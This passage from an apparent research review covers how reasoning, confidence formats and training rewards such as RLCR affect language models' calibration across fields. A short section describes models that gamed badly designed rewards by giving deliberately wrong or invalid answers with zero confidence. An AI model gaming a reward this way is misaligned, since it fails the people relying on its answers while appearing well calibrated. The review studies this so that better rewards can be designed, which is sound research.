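| Mathematics | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.188 → 0.108 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.341 → 0.472 |

Working through a problem barely changed calibration on recall and improved it in mathematics for both models. On logic puzzles, it improved GPT-5.4's calibration but made Claude's much worse, and Claude's AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Kale suggests that long reasoning sometimes creates false certainty. However, the experiment limited outputs to 450 tokens, which may have cut off some of the solutions that Claude then had to rate. Claude's result on logic puzzles may also be an exception, because in a sample of 200 wrong answers across models and tasks, confidence generally fell after the attempt, even for answers with invented facts (from 84% to 76%).

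Models decline to answer at different rates, which complicates the SimpleQA comparison. Across SimpleQA and a second factual set, Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unanswered, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B left 76 and Skywork-32B left 63. Zeng and colleagues calculated calibration only on the questions each model attempted, which favours a model that declines when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 10 right. Its ECE is 0.70. If it declines 50 of the questions it would have got wrong, it gets 10 out of 50 right, and its ECE falls to 0.60 with no change in confidence.

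The reasoning model's ECE on SimpleQA could therefore be worse partly because it answered questions that the ordinary model avoided. This is still worse for users, because "I don't know" is more useful than a confident wrong answer. But reasoning models do not always have worse calibration on recall. DeepSeek-R1 had a better ECE on SimpleQA than DeepSeek-V3 (0.324 against 0.515), although it too declined far fewer questions.

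### Comparing two models or lengthening one model's thinking

A reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart differ both in training and in how much they write before answering, so comparing them can't show which difference affects calibration. Yoon and colleagues ran two further experiments to address this.

In the first experiment, they stopped each model after every tenth of its chain of thought and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' Brier scores generally improved steadily as the chain went on. The ordinary models showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA they scored best before writing any reasoning. In the second experiment, they gave ordinary models three examples of a reasoning model's slow thinking to imitate. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and the other two models in that test also improved. Differences in training therefore can't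 fully explain why reasoning models are better calibrated.

These experiments range from no reasoning to a chain of the model's usual length. When Yoon and colleagues extended finished chains by adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue, calibration didn't necessarily improve. Mei and colleagues compared low reasoning effort with high effort, rather than reasoning with no reasoning, so their results may mostly describe what happens after the first useful stretch of reasoning. The two studies are compatible if the first stretch prompts a model to consider alternatives and later stretches help only when they lead to more correct answers.

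Very long reasoning chains could reduce accuracy. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) forced two open models to reason for between 500 and 16,000 tokens. R1-32B's accuracy on GPQA Diamond peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, a drop of only about five questions out of 198. Answering each question once can't produce some of the other accuracies, such as 54.9%, so the researchers may have averaged several runs without saying so.

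The evidence from individual answers is stronger. On AIME, R1-32B changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right after about 7,000 tokens. This shift came at about 2,000 tokens on easier mathematics problems and about 8,000 on the hardest. In one case, the model correctly counted 220 arrangements, then changed its answer to 198 to correct a supposed overcount.

Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy rather than calibration. Confidence tended to drop when answers changed from right to wrong (a correlation of 0.63), which would limit the increase in overconfidence that would occur if confidence stayed high.

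Extremely long reasoning probably explains little of the disagreement between the main studies. Zeng and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 tokens and still found large improvements in mathematics and science. In the climate and cancer experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings had already risen at budgets of a few hundred tokens.

### Does the measure of confidence matter?

The format in which models state their confidence can change the result. With the ten labelled bins that Yoon and colleagues mainly used, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE on TriviaQA 0.087 lower than that of Qwen2.5-32B. When the models wrote a plain number instead, the difference shrank to 0.011. With plain numbers on NonambigQA, the reasoning model had a better ECE in only one of four pairs, although it was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (higher AUROC) in all four. Mei and colleagues asked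 for a number from 0 to 100, so format may account for part of the disagreement.

Reasoning can make token probabilities a worse signal of confidence even when other signals improve. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images, with and without a chain of thought. It measured how well each signal ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random. The table shows the scores for Qwen3-VL-8B without and then with a chain of thought. "Self-check" is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct, and "agreement" is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one.

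| Image task | Token probability | Self-check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying pet breeds | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| General knowledge | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| Expert-level questions | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| Mathematics | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.473 → 0.557 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

With reasoning, token probabilities became less informative on all four tasks. Agreement improved on three and worsened only on pet breeds, where reasoning also slightly lowered accuracy. Researchers could therefore reach largely opposite conclusions about how reasoning affects this model's confidence, depending on which of the two they measured.

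*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in text classification. Reasoning improved overall accuracy at spotting unsafe text, but pushed token probabilities towards 0 or 1 even when the model was wrong. In one example, the model's probability that a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. This overconfidence matters when a company can tolerate few false alarms. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of safe texts, a fine-tuned Llama model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

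Reasoning modestly improved verbalized confidence in the same study, but verbalized confidence was a much poorer signal to begin with. On several datasets, it detected no unsafe text at the 1% limit. The improvement from reasoning therefore doesn't mean that verbalized confidence is the best measure.

Researchers can correct some of the inflation in token probabilities by dividing the model's raw score for each possible answer by a number called a temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. They choose the temperature using separate questions with known answers, and a higher temperature makes the model less confident. *ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) examined these scores after cutting off Qwen3.5-27B's thinking at several points. The best temperature rose from 1.61 with no thinking to 4.07 after a full chain of thought, while accuracy rose from 61.8% to 82.7%.

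Suppose a model's raw scores favour one of two answers by 4 points, which corresponds to 98% confidence. The temperature correction reduces this to 92% if the model hasn't thought and 73% if it has thought fully. The correction is larger after thinking because raw confidence grew faster than accuracy. Using a separate temperature for each length of thinking kept ECE between 0.017 and 0.036.

Like other rescaling methods, this correction mostly keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it is unlikely to repair most of the ranking loss that Welch and colleagues found.

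### How can reasoning both lower and raise confidence?

When reasoning improves calibration, the best-supported explanation is that the model considers alternatives and revises its reasoning. Yoon and colleagues tested this by editing R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's chains of thought, mostly with GPT-4.1, and asking the model again for its answer and confidence.

| Chain of thought | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on NonambigQA |
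|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| No explicit reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| No hedges, such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| No chain of thought | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Reasoning seems to improve calibration mostly because the model generates reasons for doubt while working through the question. When the reasoning chain contained only support for the final answer, calibration was about as poor as with no chain. Explicit reasoning about confidence made little difference.

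However, the edits changed more than the line of argument. In one example, the original chain considers whether Britain, Canada, Sweden or Norway might award the Order of the Elephant before settling on Denmark. The edit that removed these alternatives also removed every hedge and left only four short sentences. Some of the damage attributed to losing alternatives may come from losing hedges or from the shorter text.

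Hedges also seem to lower the model's confidence on right and wrong answers alike. Removing them made the model more overconfident but raised its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.782 to 0.837. Without them, it mostly chose a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and those two levels separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

Reasoning can raise a model's confidence because the reasoning chain reveals the answer before the model gives its final answer. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. Once the chain includes the conclusion that an object is three inches long, the model assigns a high probability to "three" as the next word of its answer, whether or not it is correct. That probability reflects only the answer's consistency with the chain.

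Welch and colleagues tested this by blanking out every mention of the final answer in the reasoning chain while keeping the answer fixed. On the general-knowledge task, the ranking score of token probabilities rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 measured without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Because the answers didn't change, better accuracy can't explain the recovery. Chain length doesn't explain the inflated confidence, since longer chains tended to go with lower confidence.

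This is strong evidence about token probabilities on that task, but weaker evidence about verbalized confidence, because the self-check and agreement scores hardly depended on how often the answer appeared in the reasoning chain.

Hiremath and Hiremath's early-commitment theory would apply a similar process to verbalized confidence. Their proofs assume that later reasoning can't change whether the answer is right, but in their experiment Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 46% without reasoning to 74% with the most reasoning, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy halved. They also controlled the amount of reasoning with instructions, such as asking for two or three sentences, rather than by enforcing token limits.

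*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) provides better evidence that verbalized confidence reflects a model's commitment to its answer. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it was shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Among four models without reasoning, confidence ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for ratings in words and 0.20 for numerical ratings, but only 0.02 for token probabilities.

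Kumaran found the same pattern for verbalized confidence in four reasoning models. If a chain of thought makes a model more likely to keep an answer, the model's stated confidence could rise without any gain in accuracy. The study didn't test whether longer reasoning has this effect, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

A single chain of thought can lower confidence by considering rival answers and raise it by repeatedly supporting one answer. An experiment by Mei and colleagues fits this account fairly well. They gave a model's chain of thought to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to reassess how likely the answer was to be correct. A neutral request slightly worsened average calibration, but asking the copy to look for flaws generally improved it. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini benefited, especially on SimpleQA. When asked to look for flaws, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more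 overconfident, and the share of its answers rated between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

### Which results bear on graded scientific claims?

Reasoning can affect the two senses of calibration differently. If it lowers a model's confidence in a wrong IPCC label from 90% to 60%, correctness calibration may improve, but the label is still as far from the experts' label as before. If it also changes the model's label for another finding from a correct "medium" to "high", agreement with the experts gets worse. So Yoon and colleagues could be right that reasoning improves correctness calibration even if Lacombe and colleagues are right that it makes models overstate expert confidence.

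The large gains in competition mathematics are weak evidence about graded claims, because predicting a claim's label without the underlying evidence depends heavily on memory. The results on factual questions are more relevant but mixed. The task involves more reasoning when the model can read the studies, but the medical results showed no consistent benefit from reasoning there either.

The results on token probabilities matter little for the existing climate and cancer tests, which score the label a model writes. They would matter if researchers used those probabilities to decide which labels a specialist should check. For a reasoning model, agreement among several samples would probably be a safer basis for that decision.

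The sharp fall in "I don't know" answers may be the most relevant finding. Expert scales also include categories for withholding judgement, such as IARC's "not classifiable" and Cochrane's "uncertain effect". If reasoning training makes models less likely to use these categories, they will give definite answers where specialists gave none. That would fit the rise in Gemini 2.5 Flash's cancer ratings when thinking was on. However, Zeng and colleagues studied older open models on factual questions, and nobody has tested the connection.

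Researchers could test this by giving a current model the same claims with thinking on and off, and asking each time for a label and the probability that it is correct. This would show whether thinking changes the model's agreement with experts, its correctness calibration or both. They could also edit the chains of thought, as Yoon and colleagues did, to remove either the evidence against a claim or the evidence for it. If one-sided reasoning causes the overstatement, removing the evidence against a claim should raise its rating, and removing the evidence for it should lower the rating.

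## Does calibration achieved in one field carry over to another?

Correctness calibration carries over only partly from one field to another. Models adjust their confidence too little for difficulty, so a model that is well calibrated on moderately hard questions tends to be overconfident on harder ones and underconfident on easier ones. Training with a reward for accurate confidence improves calibration in new fields, but the gains are uneven and were weak on the only set of expert-level science questions tested.

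### How much does calibration vary between fields?

Michael and colleagues gave the same 11 models six sets of questions, so each model's calibration can be compared across subjects. The table shows their published results averaged over the models, with overconfidence in percentage points.

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 96% | 91% | −5 | 0.07 |
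| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 94% | 82% | −12 | 0.15 |
| True/false trivia (BoolQ) | 82% | 92% | +10 | 0.11 |
| Law school logic puzzles (LSAT-AR) | 59% | 84% | +25 | 0.30 |
| Age at death (LifeEval) | 53% | 61% | +7 | 0.10 |
| Judging given answers, about half of them false (HaluEval) | 52% | 69% | +17 | 0.18 |

A model's calibration on one question set poorly predicted its calibration on another. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest ECE of all 11 models on true/false trivia (0.04) and on judging given answers (0.02). But it had the highest ECE on science trivia (0.15), where it got 98% right but stated only 83% confidence. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.08 on true/false trivia and 0.45 on judging given answers, which it rated 96% likely to be correct on average.

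Difficulty, which depends on the model as well as the subject, explains much of this variation. On the logic puzzles, four models got about 96% right and stated 94% confidence on average, so they were slightly underconfident. The other seven averaged 37% right but stated 78% confidence, so they were overconfident by 41 points. All 11 models answered the same 86 questions, so the subject alone can't explain the difference.

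LifeEval isolates difficulty better because all its questions are about the same subject. Michael and colleagues calculated a coefficient for how much overconfidence rises as the questions get harder. At 0, confidence falls in step with accuracy, and at 1, confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. The average was 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models.

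Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the official life tables behind the questions. An AI judge found strong signs of this in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, but in less than 1% of answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The two Claude models' coefficients (0.18 and 0.33) were still well below GPT-4o's 0.60, so memorisation doesn't fully explain the reasoning models' advantage.

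### Does the subject matter apart from difficulty?

The biology forecasts that Igoe and colleagues collected are the best evidence that the subject itself affects calibration. Because true and false hypotheses were balanced in all three areas, AUROC roughly measures how hard each area was for a model. The table uses their version of calibration error, which is calculated without bins.

| Area | Claude Opus 5: AUROC | Claude Opus 5: calibration error | GPT-5.6-Sol: AUROC | GPT-5.6-Sol: calibration error |
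|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects on gene activity | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Genes that cancer cells depend on | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Genetic variants and human traits | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Both models were best at ranking hypotheses about cancer genes, but they were best calibrated on genetic variants. If difficulty alone explained the differences in calibration, they should have been best calibrated on cancer genes too.

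The models may have been relying on how often such hypotheses are true in real research. Only about 9% of the drug measurements in the source data show a significant effect, and about 10% of the pairs of genes and cell lines show a dependency. The genetics data come from a catalogue of published associations, which contains few negative results. A model relying on these rates would give probabilities that were too low for drug effects and gene dependencies, but not for genetic associations. Telling models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration, which fits this explanation, but worsened their rankings.

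Differences between medical specialties are harder to establish. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested ten open models and three from OpenAI on 1,810 exam questions from 11 clinical specialties. They mostly measured confidence by how much ten sampled answers agreed. They conclude that the reliability of a model's confidence depends on the specialty and the type of question.

The study's results by specialty support this only weakly. GPT-4.1 answered 89% of the cardiology questions and 90% of the gastroenterology questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. Each specialty had 145 questions, so each AUROC is based on only about 15 wrong answers, and GPT-4o-mini showed almost no gap (0.71 and 0.72). Paediatrics was more consistent, with the highest or second-highest AUROC among the six common specialties for all three OpenAI models. The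 study also reports calibration scores for these models, but some are lower than is possible given the accuracy and AUROC in the same tables.

The most accurate model in a specialty isn't always the best calibrated. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B got about 89% right and Llama-3.1-70B about 85%, but the Llama model had the better Brier score. A hospital that chose a model by accuracy could therefore get less reliable confidence estimates.

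### What happens when the right answer is missing?

Calibration can deteriorate sharply even when the subject stays the same. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 medical exam questions, then repeated them with the right option replaced by "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which became the correct choice. The table shows the results for both versions.

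| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% → 19% | 81% → 69% | 0.040 → 0.600 |
| GPT-4o | 78% → 38% | 91% → 86% | 0.119 → 0.486 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% → 37% | 90% → 87% | 0.193 → 0.491 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75% → 16% | 91% → 97% | 0.171 → 0.814 |
| Mistral-7B | 50% → 24% | 99% → 100% | 0.489 → 0.760 |

GPT-5 was the best calibrated of the five models on the normal questions, but it was worse calibrated than both older OpenAI models on the altered ones. Its accuracy fell by 64 points, while its confidence fell by only 12. Good calibration on a standard exam therefore carried over poorly to questions that broke the exam's usual rules.

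However, the altered questions are somewhat unfair. They still contained all their clinical information, so "insufficient information" wasn't strictly true. A doctor who knew the answer would notice that it was missing from the list. This may explain some of the drop in accuracy, but it doesn't justify high confidence in a wrong option.

In another part of the study, Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept the correct answer among the options and added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete. The warnings removed nothing from the questions, and accuracy and stated confidence barely changed. GPT-5 was already well calibrated on these questions, so there was no good reason for its stated confidence to fall. The researchers nevertheless treat the steady confidence as a failure to recognise uncertainty.

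### Can developers correct confidence after the fact?

If a model's confidence is wrong in a regular way, a developer can correct it without retraining the model. A common method, Platt scaling, uses two fitted numbers, a and b. It first turns the stated probability p into log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), and then calculates a new probability:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × L + b))).

The number b raises or lowers every probability, while a spreads them out or pulls them together. The developer fits both numbers to examples with known outcomes. When there are two possible answers, temperature scaling, which Ding and colleagues used, is the same method with b fixed at zero.

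Suppose a model gives 20% to hypotheses that turn out true 40% of the time, and 50% to hypotheses that turn out true 60% of the time. Setting a to 0.585 and b to 0.405 corrects both. The same values lower a stated 80% to 77%, so this correction mostly raises the low probabilities. As with other rescaling methods, AUROC stays the same.

Igoe and colleagues found that this method brought models that hadn't trained on their biology task close to the calibration of models that had. However, the method needs hypotheses with known outcomes.

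The possible gain from rescaling also depends on the field. Rescaling can lower the Brier score by at most roughly its reliability component. For Claude Opus 5, this component was about 0.11 for both drug effects and cancer genes, but only about 0.01 for genetic variants, judging from the published figures. A correction fitted to the drug forecasts would raise the model's probabilities considerably and probably make it overconfident about genetic variants.

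A correction that works in one field can fail in another where a different share of hypotheses is true. Suppose a corrected model gives 60% confidence in a field where half of the hypotheses are true. In a field where only 10% are true, evidence of the same strength would justify only 14%. The log-odds must fall by 2.2, the difference between the log-odds of 50% and 10%. A developer who knows the new rate can subtract this amount from b without any labelled examples, as long as the model assesses evidence equally well in both fields. Otherwise, the only safe approach is to label examples from the new field.

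A small set of labelled examples gives only a rough correction. If a model is right about half the time, 100 examples measure its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 to within about 5.

Even fitting a method on questions from the same field doesn't guarantee good calibration. Testoni and Calixto had three models produce sets of answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. They sampled 20 answers to each question and kept every option that appeared often enough, with a threshold fitted on 320 other questions per specialty. Llama-3.1-70B's sets included the right answer only 85.5% of the time. Its results ranged from 83% to 90% across specialties, but with 145 questions in each, chance could explain that range.

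They also fitted a confidence correction for each of two reasoning models, based on the length of the chain of thought, the number of questions the model asked itself and the number of times it wrote "Wait". On the common specialties, this gave an ECE of 0.014 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.039 for s1.1-32B, better than agreement among ten samples (0.051 and 0.065). But writing "Wait" more often lowered the estimated confidence for the DeepSeek model and raised it for s1.1-32B. This kind of correction would therefore have to be refitted for each model and checked in each field.

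### How can a reward teach accurate confidence?

Ordinary reasoning training gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence after its answer and subtract the squared error of that confidence. They call the method RLCR, for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

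reward = c − (q − c)².

Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows what it earns for different levels of stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

The model earns most by stating 60%, its true chance of being right. For an answer with any chance p of being right, the average reward works out as

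p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, which rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately. The remaining term, p², is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model can't gain by giving a worse answer that is easier to be sure about.

Without the points for correctness, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect.

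A logarithmic penalty can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than a model's best answer. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.07 on average, even with accurate confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer would earn 0. In a simple guessing game, a model trained with this penalty gave an invalid answer almost every time. This didn't happen on real questions, where accuracy was 59.5% with the logarithmic penalty and 62.1% with the squared penalty.

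### Does RLCR work outside its training field?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model couldn't answer every question reliably. On standard HotpotQA questions, ECE was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after RLCR, with about the same accuracy.

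The model's average expected calibration error (ECE) on six other question sets was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR. The results varied considerably between sets.

| Question set | Accuracy with RLCR | ECE before training | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
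| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

RLCR worked best on TriviaQA, where the model's accuracy was close to the 62% it reached on HotpotQA. On sets where accuracy was very low or very high, the model's confidence stayed too close to the middle. Assuming nearly all the calibration error went in one direction, its confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of only about 15 points, while its accuracy differed by 79 points. The model therefore seems to have learned from the reward a reasonable level of confidence for questions like those in training, but only a limited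 ability to adjust it for difficulty.

On CommonsenseQA, RLCR made calibration much worse than before training. Damani and colleagues point out that the stated confidence of the model with ordinary training was always between 85% and 100%, which happened to be close to its 91% accuracy on this dataset. This reasonably explains why overconfidence looked good there, but the RLCR model was still badly underconfident.

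GPQA is the dataset closest to the scientific claims in climate and cancer assessments, and its results are the least encouraging. RLCR removed most of the model's overconfidence on these questions, lowering ECE from 0.51 to 0.16. But the model's confidence did little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, since its AUROC of 0.55 was barely above chance. Its Brier score of 0.27 was worse than the 0.24 it would have received by giving every answer 42% confidence.

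RLCR still did better on average than the alternatives in the study. All the methods started from the same model, were trained on HotpotQA and were tested on the same six other datasets.

| Method | Average ECE on the six other sets |
|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.21 |
| Ordinary training plus a second model that predicts correctness | 0.24 |
| Ordinary training, then a calibration reward for the confidence part only | 0.25 |
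| Half a point for "I don't know" | 0.35 |
| Ordinary training | 0.46 |

Rewarding "I don't know" only teaches a model whether its chance of being right is above or below a threshold, which may be why this method did less well. The leading methods performed similarly, and results varied much more between question sets than between these methods.

Other experiments in the study gave similar results. Training with RLCR on mathematics instead of HotpotQA produced an average ECE of 0.25 on five datasets from other subjects, compared with 0.49 for ordinary training. A short warm-up with examples of how to analyse uncertainty lowered ECE to 0.18 but also reduced accuracy from 51% to 44%. The model had often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. One extra line in the prompt raised accuracy to 50%. RLCR also helped two other models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B,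 on datasets they had not been trained on. All of these models are small, so the results may not hold for the strongest current ones.

### What carries over between areas of biology?

Igoe and colleagues ran a stricter test by leaving out one whole area of biology at a time. They took a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that outputs a probability directly, trained it on two of their three areas, and tested it on the third. They then calculated how much of the gain from training on all three areas it kept.

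| Area left out of training | Brier score, no training | Brier score, trained on the other two | Brier score, trained on all three | Calibration gain kept | Gain in resolution kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
| Cancer genes | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic variants | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

The model kept more than half of its improvement in calibration but almost none of its improvement in resolution, the ability to separate true hypotheses from false ones. In two of the three areas, it still scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

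Even the calibration result may be less general than it looks. Half of the hypotheses in every area were true, so a model could improve its calibration in a new area just by moving its answers towards 50%. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this balance may explain the transfer. Testing the same model on an area where 10% of the hypotheses were true would show whether it had learned anything beyond this shift.

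Genetic variants probably fared worst because success there depends heavily on knowing about particular genes and traits. A model trained on all three areas gave the correct outcome for genetic variants an average probability of 73% before seeing any evidence. Training on only drugs and cancer genes couldn't have taught it those facts. Tayebi Arasteh's probes for evidence grades also did little better than chance on a grading framework left out of their training, so poor transfer isn't limited to biology.

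### Could a model learn from graded expert labels?

RLCR needs a grader that can mark each answer right or wrong. The biology models learned from experiments with a yes-or-no result, but a label such as "medium confidence" has no such outcome. The simplest solution is to treat the experts' label as the right answer. The model would choose a label, state how likely it was to match the experts', and receive the usual RLCR reward. This would train the model's correctness calibration on the labelling task, but "medium" and "very high" would count as equally wrong when the experts had said "low".

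A better reward would take the order of the labels into account. The model could give a probability to each level, and the ranked probability score, a standard measure in weather forecasting, could supply the penalty:

penalty = Σ (F_k − O_k)², summed over the levels k.

F_k is the total probability that the model gives to level k and all lower levels. O_k is 1 if the experts' level is k or lower, and 0 otherwise.

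Suppose the experts' label is "low" and two models each give it a probability of 30%. The first gives 60% to "medium" and 10% to "high", and its penalty is 0.7² + 0.1² = 0.50. The second gives 10% to "high" and 60% to "very high", and its penalty is 0.7² + 0.7² + 0.6² = 1.34. A squared penalty that ignored the order of the labels would be 0.86 for both.

As with RLCR, a model would score best on average by stating its true probabilities. The score wouldn't need extra points for correctness, because the model can't swap the claim the researchers chose for an easier one. But like slope and bias, the score treats all steps between levels as equal.

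This reward would teach a model to predict what a panel decided, including the panel's mistakes. If several panels had graded each claim independently, researchers could train the model on the share of panels that chose each level, which would also teach it where specialists disagree. Grading by several panels would take much more expert time.

Researchers could also avoid graded labels and use later evidence as the outcome. They could show a model the early trials of a treatment and reward it for predicting whether a later, larger trial confirmed the benefit. This would be close to what Igoe and colleagues did in biology. It would improve correctness calibration, but the model's forecasts might still differ from the experts' confidence.

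Researchers have already trained models on graded labels, but with simpler methods. Lacombe and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on IPCC labels, and Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on medical evidence grades. Neither experiment rewarded a language model for the confidence it stated.

A useful next experiment would be to train a model on IPCC labels with the ranked penalty and test it on GRADE ratings, then do the reverse. Researchers would first rewrite all the claims in one plain style, and would compare the trained model with one that always predicts the usual mix of labels in the new field. If the trained model got only the mix right, it would have learned how often experts are confident. To show that it had learned to judge evidence, it would also have to rank strong claims above weak ones in the new field.
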